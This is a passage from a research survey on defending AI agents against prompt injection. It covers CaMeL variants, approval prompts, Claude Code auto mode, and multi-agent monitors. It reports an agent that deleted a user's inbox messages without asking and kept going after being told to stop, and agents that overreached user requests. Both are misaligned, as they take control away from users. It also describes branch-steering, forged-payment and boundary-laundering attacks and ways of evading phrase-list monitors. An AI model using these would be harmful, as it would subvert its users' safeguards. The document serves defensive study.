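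In CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL, the planner writes a long program with a branch for each thing that might appear on the screen. While it runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second call checks the description against a prediction, such as that a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran.

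The researchers tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and their headline figures depend on how many attempts an agent gets. Without a defense, the small open model UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks that software could check, in one attempt each. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 when given three. The reported improvement of 19 percent compares three attempts with one. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on the 109 tasks it had already solved without a defense. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 28 percent of them in one attempt and 57 percent in five. Getting the higher figures in practice would require a way to recognize which attempt had worked, and failed attempts would have to do no harm.

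Foerster and colleagues write that CaMeL-NOVA "adds 1.88×" tokens over the undefended agent, and that Fides-NOVA, their version of FIDES, adds 29.6×. These appear to be multiples of the undefended agent's total use, since the next figure in the comparison is a total. Fides-NOVA uses far more tokens because it calls the planner again at every step with the full history. Its results were similar to CaMeL-NOVA's, but only after the researchers let the planner receive answers to yes-or-no queries. A planner that can keep making these queries could eventually obtain everything on the screen, so the researchers also limited the number of steps and how often the planner could reuse an answer.

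Hostile text on the screen can't add actions to these plans, but it can influence which branch runs and where the agent clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated two attacks:

- In the first, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying structure stopped this for simple image advertisements, but not for advertisements that supply their own page code.
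- In the second, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model choose the wrong link on a medical site and give a plausible reason for it. This got past the strongest check they tried, a second model from a different developer, even after they set it to accept many false alarms.

These attackers had the advantage of knowing the task and being able to roughly predict the plan. The pixel attack also used the inner workings of the vision model, which anyone can download. But closing a cookie notice is an easy step to predict, so the first attack doesn't seem far-fetched.

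### CaMeL with its policies on and off

Garby and colleagues give the best evidence on how much CaMeL's policies contribute. They also built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents where every value has a label. They gave a machine-checked proof that secret or untrusted inputs can't affect results with less restrictive labels, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Randori, their agent written in LLMbda, tests its program in a simulated environment before running it in the real one. Its programs can also endorse a value, marking untrusted data as trusted at a point chosen before the agent reads anything from outside.

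The researchers ran CaMeL and Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. They then paired each task with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs an action that the plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the plan might already include the actions the attack needs.

| Agent and model | Task runs completed, no attack | Resisted: action outside the plan | Resisted: action possibly in the plan |
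|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |

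The 48 runs come from only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are wide. With policies on, CaMeL's reported success rate is 37.5 percent, plus or minus 26.6 points. A margin that large is possible only if six tasks succeeded on all three runs and the other ten never did. The policies evidently prevented CaMeL from completing particular tasks rather than making it less reliable in general.

The security columns count only finished runs. A full set for the first kind of attack would be 291 runs, but CaMeL with GPT-5.2 finished fewer than 100 under either setting. Among finished runs, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. On this suite, CaMeL's policies lowered utility by roughly 30 points. They stopped fewer than one attack in a hundred because the separation between the two models had already stopped nearly all of them.

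That would be a poor tradeoff if AgentDojo's attacks were typical, but most of them try to add an action, which a fixed plan prevents. An attacker who knows about the plan would target the values in it, as in the test by Ji and colleagues in which CaMeL let a stranger into a house. AgentDojo's banking suite gives little idea of how often the policies would stop such attacks.

CaMeL's code probably didn't cause the lost utility. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a separate system with similar policies, which completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on.

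### When the user says to obey a document

Two attacks succeeded against Randori in 1,296 runs with three models. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori endorsed the contents, because the task required it, and made the attacker's payment.

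Without the ability to endorse data, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks. The number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Three of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, which is impossible if untrusted data can never influence a payment. Tasks of this kind also account for many of FIDES's failures in banking. With its policies off, CaMeL responded to one of these tasks by writing a program that could turn the file's contents into almost any tool call. This gave the attacker the control that the fixed plan was meant to remove.

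Labels can't settle these cases because the genuine bill and the forged one are in the same file and have the same label. A policy that allows payments based on the file would pay the forger, while one that forbids them would leave the real creditor unpaid. Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed trust label that lists everyone who could have written the data. A policy using it could accept payment details from a file that only the landlord can change, but this wouldn't help when the attacker can change the file too.

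Garby and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that four independent systems have now run into this same limit. Randori and CaMeL both failed on the payment. CaMeL, FIDES and a system called TACIT shared the other failure, on the quoted hotel review, where the agent passed on text that the user had asked to see. That failure was mostly due to a weakness in how AgentDojo scores an attack.

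In the payment case, the missing information is which payment the user meant to make. The TypeGuard paper suggests asking the user for confirmation when no safe policy would allow what the task requires. For a bill, the request can specify a name, an account number and an amount.

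## Asking the user for approval

An approval step gives the user a chance to tell a forged bill from a genuine one when both have the same label. When the model proposes a tool call, the agent's software holds the call and asks the user to approve it. If the user agrees, the software runs the call. If not, it returns a refusal to the model, which can try something else.

The software has to control when the agent asks for approval, because a fooled model could skip the question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the model's context, so nothing enforced it.

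### Questions for the user

Developers usually add approval steps because an action is risky, but Xiang and colleagues think ambiguity is a more basic reason for them. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, even a perfect model can't determine which emails that user considers urgent.

In Xiang and colleagues' other, harder example, a developer asks an agent to look into a bug report and propose a fix. The report's steps for reproducing the bug include downloading and running a script. The developer may want the agent to do whatever it takes to reproduce the bug, but may also have a rule against running unknown code. Only the developer can decide which matters more, but even the developer may not know whether the script is safe. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that people also follow malicious instructions they find online.

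To limit interruptions, they suggest asking more questions at the start and learning from the answers, as a new human assistant would.

### What an approval covers

When a user approves a tool by name, the approval doesn't restrict the arguments the agent passes to it. If the user lets the agent "send email" for the rest of the session, the agent can email a stranger as well as the intended recipient.

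Showing the full command doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a setup script with Python. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. User review played a part in 105 of the paper's 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fall into both groups.

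An approval should apply to one exact tool call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the software records the tool, file and recipient that the user reviewed, and checks again if the arguments change. The software should arguably check the file's contents too, since an agent could rewrite a file after the user has agreed to send it.

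A tool's description can also change after the user approves it, for example if the description comes from a remote server. Software on the user's side can save the approved description and ask for approval again if the description changes. This won't detect changes to the server's code if the description stays the same.

Asking the user to approve every exact call produces a lot of prompts. According to Yan, ConLeash, the consent system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), compromises by reusing an earlier approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments.

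### What the user needs to see

Even seeing the exact arguments of a tool call may not give the user enough information to approve it safely. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A hostile note from a vendor causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The user can detect the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

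Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact call and what it would do given the earlier steps. In this example, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Monitoring software generates this explanation from its own records, so a manipulated model can't write it. The user can also open the recorded events behind it.

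They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time per decision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
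| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The test probably made them more careful than usual, because in ordinary use unsafe requests are much rarer and users see far more than 12 prompts. The statement also depends on the monitor, which found 89.2 percent of violations in a separate test.

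Most products show users little information when asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of their prompts display a raw command on a single line. ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, in its default setting, ask for permission without any context.

### How carefully people check

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules cover anything run through Python or Node, which in practice allows almost any command.

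Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though it comes from a company promoting an alternative to manual approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Developers might be more careful with their own code, but they would have to be much more careful for approval to be a dependable defense.

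*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click to approve something every ten seconds would defeat the point of working faster.

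Approval prompts can fail even when users aren't fatigued. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40 percent of these, although 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For example, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

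Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions outside the request, they approved 67 percent of them. The share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action. The reason isn't clear, but letting users write rules doesn't help much if most of those rules require the agent to ask again later.

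### What current products ask about

Claude Code used to ask by default before changing files or running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the mode handles each call:

1. Calls that only read or search files run immediately, as do calls that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code.
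2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the developer can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the call. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to connected applications.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so a hostile email can't influence it directly. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

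In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. So the classifier has trouble with the kind of ambiguity that Xiang and colleagues would refer to the user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

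Codex asks for approval of connected tools based on the side effects they declare, and it also has an automatic review mode. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested Codex and Claude with hidden instructions. Automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. No attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with auto mode off, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds.

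### Measuring autonomy

An agent that tracks data labels can ask for approval only when a call fails its policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures the benefit as autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without approval while security holds. If an agent takes 40 consequential actions and needs approval for 10, its autonomy is

(40 − 10) / 40 = 75%.

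The paper's experiments use two measures. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across all completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each. Suppose the agent above attempts 20 tasks and completes 16. Of those 16, twelve need no approval, two need one each, and two need four each. The load is 10, TCR@0 is 60 percent, TCR@1 is 70 percent and TCR@4 is 80 percent. Load has to be read alongside the completion rate, because an agent can lower its load by failing more tasks.

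The paper also introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, but its planner isn't given the policies. Prudentia includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and tracks the label of the planner's context. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next.

If the agent only needs to show the variable's contents to the user, it opens the variable without asking and accepts the more restrictive label. If it needs to act on the contents, it can ask the user to endorse them as trusted. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

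This saves effort but makes each decision more important. If the user overlooks a hostile eleventh item, the trust check will no longer stop the agent from acting on it. The paper leaves the design of the endorsement prompt to future work.

On AgentDojo, the ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential call, while FIDES and Prudentia needed it only for calls that failed the policy:

| Model | Approvals, ordinary agent | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, Prudentia | Completed without approval, ordinary agent (%) | Completed without approval, FIDES (%) | Completed without approval, Prudentia (%) |
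|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 28.0 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 24.3 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 35.1 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

Prudentia did better than FIDES with the three reasoning models, especially GPT-5, but with GPT-4o it did worse and cost about twice as much per task.

WASP tests browser agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia stopped all the attacks and never needed the user's approval. However, the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, which doesn't require acting on untrusted text.

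No people took part in either test. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that users would approve legitimate ones and stop attacks. The results therefore show how many prompts a user would face but not how well they would answer them.

### Asking only at the start

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, try to avoid approvals during the task altogether. Their system, SA-CUA, is for agents that operate a screen, and it works as follows:

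1. A classifier checks whether the request describes the values the agent will need. It returns a request such as "follow the instructions on screen" to the user for more detail.
2. The system hides the whole screen from the planning model, then reveals the parts that only the site or application controls. It finds these using the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that programs also provide to screen readers.
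3. A quarantined model reads the full screen and extracts values such as an address or a package name, which the planner can't read yet.
4. Before the planner uses a value in a consequential action, the system checks it against a trusted source, such as the user's contact book or what the planner already knows. Whatever produces the expected answer never sees the extracted value, and ordinary software compares the two.

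Suppose the user asks for a Python package that prints colored text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The planner can already identify termcolor as a package that does this, so the check passes. An attacker who changes the name in the post can make the check fail but can't get a different package accepted.

An automatic check can be more reliable than asking the user. The researchers tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 with its usual safeguards, and two succeeded. Both used emails from addresses that closely resembled a real colleague's, and the agent sent a sales report to the impostor. A hurried user could easily approve such an address, but an exact comparison with the contact book would reject it.

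No attacks succeeded against SA-CUA in the main tests. The table gives results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. In the attack column, an attack counts as successful if it succeeded in any of three runs. The other columns are averages.

| Tasks | Attacks succeeded, ordinary agent (%) | Completed, ordinary agent (%) | Completed, CaMeL for screens (%) | Completed, SA-CUA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and reactions, with attacks (42) | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
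| Attack presented as a step in the task (65) | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Attack replaces a value the task needs (78) | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Desktop tasks, no attack (36) | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| Web tasks, no attack (99) | – | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

SA-CUA and Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL both stopped every attack, but SA-CUA completed far more tasks. On tasks without attacks, SA-CUA still completed only a little over half as many as the undefended agent, perhaps partly because it hides too much. In a separate test, with Qwen writing the rules for what to reveal, it hid 77 percent of the trusted items. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, successful runs used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

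The guarantee also depends on which sites and contacts are trusted, and the user has to list these in advance. The researchers treat GitHub as a reference even though anyone can publish there. SA-CUA doesn't protect secrets, so the agent could still post private information in public.

Some tasks have no trusted source to check against. If a user asks the agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, the only evidence may be the seller's description. To complete such a task, SA-CUA must either give up its guarantee or ask the user to confirm the purchase.

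## Monitoring messages between agents

A message from another agent can be harder to judge than an email from a stranger. The sender belongs to the same system, so the receiving agent normally has good reason to follow its requests, even those prompted by text from outside the system.

Suppose one agent reads the mailbox and another controls the cloud drive. The user again wants to reply to John and attach the annual report. The email agent finds both John's message and the stranger's, and the stranger's text fools it into asking the file agent for the payroll as well. The file agent hasn't read either email. It receives a short request from the agent that also sends it every legitimate request, and nothing in the wording shows that a stranger prompted it.

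The attack can also work without fooling the email agent. That agent might forward its search results in full so that the file agent can work out which file John wants. The file agent then receives the stranger's instructions in a message from a trusted sender.

### Scoring agents in a graph

A monitor can represent the system as a graph, with a node for each agent and an edge for each message from one agent to another. SEAgent checks a graph like this against fixed rules. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN instead give each agent a suspicion score and disconnect those with high scores.

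Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe a monitor that runs after each round of conversation:

1. It converts each agent's statements and messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A graph neural network, a model designed to process graphs, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages. An agent's score therefore depends partly on its neighbors.
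3. The network estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing edges of the agents it classes as compromised. These agents can still receive messages, but they can't influence the others.

If *E* is the set of edges planned for the next round and *A* is the set of flagged agents, the edges that remain are

*E*′ = {(*i*, *j*) ∈ *E* : *i* ∉ *A*}.

The researchers trained the network on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, with labels showing which agents were under attack. They then tested it on systems built from five models, with the agents connected in a chain, tree or star, or at random. In some tests, they told certain agents to spread wrong answers to quiz questions. In others, they planted false information in an agent's memory or used hostile tool outputs based on InjecAgent.

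Wang and colleagues' "attack success rate" is the share of agents that behave maliciously or give wrong answers, so it includes ordinary mistakes. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star answered commonsense questions, 24.7 percent were wrong at the start. After three rounds, the share had risen to 74.4 percent without G-Safeguard and 29.1 percent with it. G-Safeguard limited the spread of wrong answers, but they acknowledge that it can't prevent the first agents from being compromised. In a cross-application attack, the first compromised agent may be the one that does the damage.

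On average, G-Safeguard lowered the rate by 21 to 22 percentage points on two sets of quiz questions, 16 points on memory attacks and 13 points on tool attacks. The tool attacks are the closest to the payroll example, and their results varied the most. With GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, the rate fell from 36.5 to 3.0 percent. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was higher with the defense on in all four layouts. In the star layout, it rose from 16.7 to 25.0 percent. The reason isn't clear, since G-Safeguard lowered the rate for most other attacks on that model.

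The monitor was trained on groups of eight agents but still worked in a group of 80, where the rate was 2.2 percent with the monitor and 22.8 percent without it.

### GUARDIAN: looking for anomalies

G-Safeguard needs labeled examples of attacks. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, avoid this by looking for anything unusual. Their graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, so it also records how the conversation develops. GUARDIAN compresses this graph and then tries to reconstruct the agents' answers and connections from the compressed version. A large error suggests that an agent doesn't fit the usual pattern. Training minimizes a combination of the two kinds of error,

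*L* = α*L*ₐ + (1 − α)*L*ₛ,

along with a term that controls the compression. Here *L*ₐ is the error in the answers, *L*ₛ is the error in the connections, and α sets their relative weight. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest anomaly score, along with its connections, before the next round. It continues training as the conversation goes on.

The main tests used four agents that debated questions with known answers. The researchers took 100 questions from each of four collections and ran every test three times. In the first setting, they let the agents' own mistakes spread. In the second, they made one agent argue for a wrong answer, and in the third, they altered messages between rounds. The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents reached the right answer when one agent was hostile.

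| System | General knowledge (%) | Math (%) | Fact checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.2 | 45.2 | 22.2 |
| Challenger: agents judge the messages they receive | 45.2 | 49.3 | 20.8 |
| Inspector: a separate agent checks and rewrites messages | 38.6 | 44.7 | 22.9 |
| DyLAN | 80.1 | 70.3 | 37.3 |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5 | 72.1 | 39.4 |

GUARDIAN did much better than an ordinary debate, but only slightly better than DyLAN, which isn't a security system. It selects useful agents as the task proceeds and stops when they agree. Most of GUARDIAN's advantage over ordinary debate could therefore come from dropping weak contributors, whether or not they are hostile. GUARDIAN's lead over DyLAN was larger in some other tests, especially in math with the older GPT-3.5. Asking a language model to judge the messages was a poor alternative, and on general knowledge it did far more harm than good.

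Debates also suit this kind of defense unusually well because all four agents had the same role, so the group could lose one and still answer the question. In the errand, only the email agent can read the mailbox, so cutting it off would stop both the stranger's attack and the reply to John. The email agent also might not look unusual, because its job is to make requests based on what it finds in emails.

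Some evidence suggests that G-Safeguard struggles outside debates. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten scenarios that combined agents' messages with records of programs, files and network connections. Only 6.5 percent of the nodes it flagged were malicious, and it found 19.1 percent of the malicious nodes. The test compared G-Safeguard with the paper's own detector, AScope, on a kind of data that G-Safeguard wasn't designed for, so the results are better evidence of where G-Safeguard can be used than of how well it does its original job.

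### ChannelGuard: checking text at each handoff

A monitor can also inspect the text itself and block only the suspicious part, so that the agents stay connected. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, tested this on a system where a planning model divides a question into subtasks, three worker models handle them, and another model writes the final answer. ChannelGuard checks:

- the user's request before it reaches the planner
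- the subtasks that the planner sends to the workers
- tool results before a worker reads them
- stored memory when a worker retrieves it
- the workers' outputs
- the combined outputs before the final model reads them

Each check compares the text with a list of 20 known attack phrases. A small program converts every sentence and phrase into numbers that represent its meaning, then calculates

risk(*t*) = max cos(*e*(*s*), *e*(*b*)),

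where *s* is any sentence in the text *t*, *b* is any phrase on the list, *e* is the conversion into numbers, and cos measures how similar two results are. A single hostile sentence can therefore trigger the check even in a long, harmless document. ChannelGuard blocks text that scores 0.60 or more. If the score is between 0.42 and 0.60, it keeps only the first two sentences. Anything lower passes unchanged.

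A check takes about 5 milliseconds and doesn't call a language model. The complete system requires more computation, because it also has Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each surviving worker output five times for safety.

### What stopped each attack

ChannelGuard's more original contribution is its method for recording what stopped an attack. Each test attack tried to get a harmless marker word into the final answer, and succeeded if the word appeared. If it didn't, software checked the run's record and credited the application if any of ChannelGuard's checks had blocked something. Otherwise, it credited the cloud provider if the provider's filter had intervened, and the model if not. This order favors ChannelGuard when more than one layer acts. However, refusals due to the safety scores count toward the model, even though the application controls that step.

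The table covers 90 attacks on each model, a third of them through tool results and the rest through stored memory. GPT-5 ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has its own filter. The other models had no provider filter.

| Model | Without ChannelGuard: stopped by provider | Without: stopped by model | Without: succeeded | With ChannelGuard: stopped by application | With: stopped by provider | With: stopped by model |
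|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 | 22 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

No attacks in this group succeeded with ChannelGuard on. Without it, some succeeded against Qwen but none against the other four models, so for those four ChannelGuard changed only what stopped the attacks.

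Hossain and colleagues think the change still matters. They call protection from a model or provider "borrowed safety" because a developer can lose it by switching to another model or cloud service. A developer who saw no successful attacks on GPT-5 might not realize that Azure's filter had stopped 54 of them. This is a good reason to record what stopped each attack, even for developers who don't plan to use ChannelGuard.

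ChannelGuard's most impressive results were against attacks in the user's own request, whose success rate fell from 80 to 3 percent on Qwen and from 77 to 10 percent on Llama. Nearly all of that reduction came from the first check, which runs before any agent sends a message.

There is much less evidence on messages between agents. The researchers ran two attacks of this kind, on Qwen and Llama only, with 30 runs each. The first planted hostile text in the workers' messages and never succeeded, even without ChannelGuard. The second pushed all the workers toward the same answer and succeeded in 2 runs on each model. ChannelGuard reduced this to zero on Qwen but left it at 2 on Llama. So few attacks succeeded without ChannelGuard that the test can't show how well the checks protect one agent from another.

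The phrase list is also easy to evade. When the researchers reworded the attacks in the user's request to avoid the listed phrases, 57 to 67 percent succeeded, about the same as without ChannelGuard. A longer list probably wouldn't help with the payroll example, because the email agent's request for a file needn't resemble an attack. The checks caused little disruption. Accuracy on 30 math problems didn't change, and ChannelGuard blocked no more than about 3 percent of harmless inputs.

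### When CaMeL agents exchange messages

CaMeL doesn't have to recognize hostile text, because its privileged model never reads outside data. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system made entirely of CaMeL agents isn't secure. The paper studies systems in which a parent agent calls child agents the way it calls tools, and each child treats its parent as the user.

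In the demonstration, a coordinator works with a database agent and a notification agent. All three use CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asks for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contains a hostile instruction to email the data to someone else.

The database agent and the coordinator run the same programs as they would without the attack, because their privileged models don't read the database's contents. The coordinator's program puts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats that sentence as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the hostile instruction in the summary and writes a program that also emails the data to the attacker.

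Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that it is hard to avoid. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool has some request that exposes it:

- If the agent that uses the tool has a child, the user can ask for a task in which the tool's output becomes part of the child's instructions.
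- If it has a parent instead, the parent can get the tool's output from the agent and then use it in a second request to the same agent.

Protecting each agent separately still has some value. In another attack, the attacker puts hostile text in public data to make a database agent open a private database. The attack works only if the agent changes its own plan after reading the text. CaMeL prevents that, and the attack failed in all five trials.

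### Separating instructions from data

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data. In the errand, it would work like this:

1. A coordinator's program asks the email agent for John's last message and stores the result in a variable.
2. The program calls the file agent with an instruction to find the file that the message asks for. It passes the message itself as a variable.
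3. The interpreter checks that the instruction doesn't depend on any tool's output. If it does, the call can't go through.
4. The file agent's privileged model reads the instruction and writes a program. Only the running program can open the variable, and the data in it keeps its record of where it came from and who may read it.

The stranger's text can no longer add a step to any agent's program. Preventing someone using John's account from getting the payroll still requires a policy on data flows, as it does with a single CaMeL agent. Multi-CaMeL keeps the labels such a policy needs, but the researchers tested it without any policies.

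The tests divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of two to four specialized agents, each group with a coordinator. Every combination of model and defense was tested against 949 attacks, and utility was measured separately on 97 tasks without attacks.

| Model | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL (%) | Attacks, separate CaMeL agents (%) | Attacks, multi-CaMeL (%) | Tasks completed, no CaMeL (%) | Tasks, separate CaMeL agents (%) | Tasks, multi-CaMeL (%) |
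|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Only about nine of 4,745 attack attempts got past the separate CaMeL agents. All nine or so used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. AgentDojo's attacks weren't written to exploit messages between agents, so an attacker who knew about this weakness would probably succeed more often.

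Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion from separate CaMeL agents to multi-CaMeL as modest for the strongest models. The drop from no defense to multi-CaMeL is larger. GPT-4.1 completed less than a third as many tasks with multi-CaMeL as without any defense. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points, with no measured security benefit because none of the attacks had worked on it without a defense. It may still be vulnerable when undefended, since the attacks weren't adapted to it. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

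The researchers also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks designed for several agents. On the 112 tasks that they judged possible, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 87.5 to 79.5 percent with multi-CaMeL, Fable 5's from 88.4 to 67.9 percent, and GPT-4.1's from 81.2 to 48.2 percent. More capable models generally lost less, though not always.

Most of the failures happened because the agents had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some cases, a child agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The parent's program continued without detecting the difference. An ordinary agent could have read the reply and asked again.

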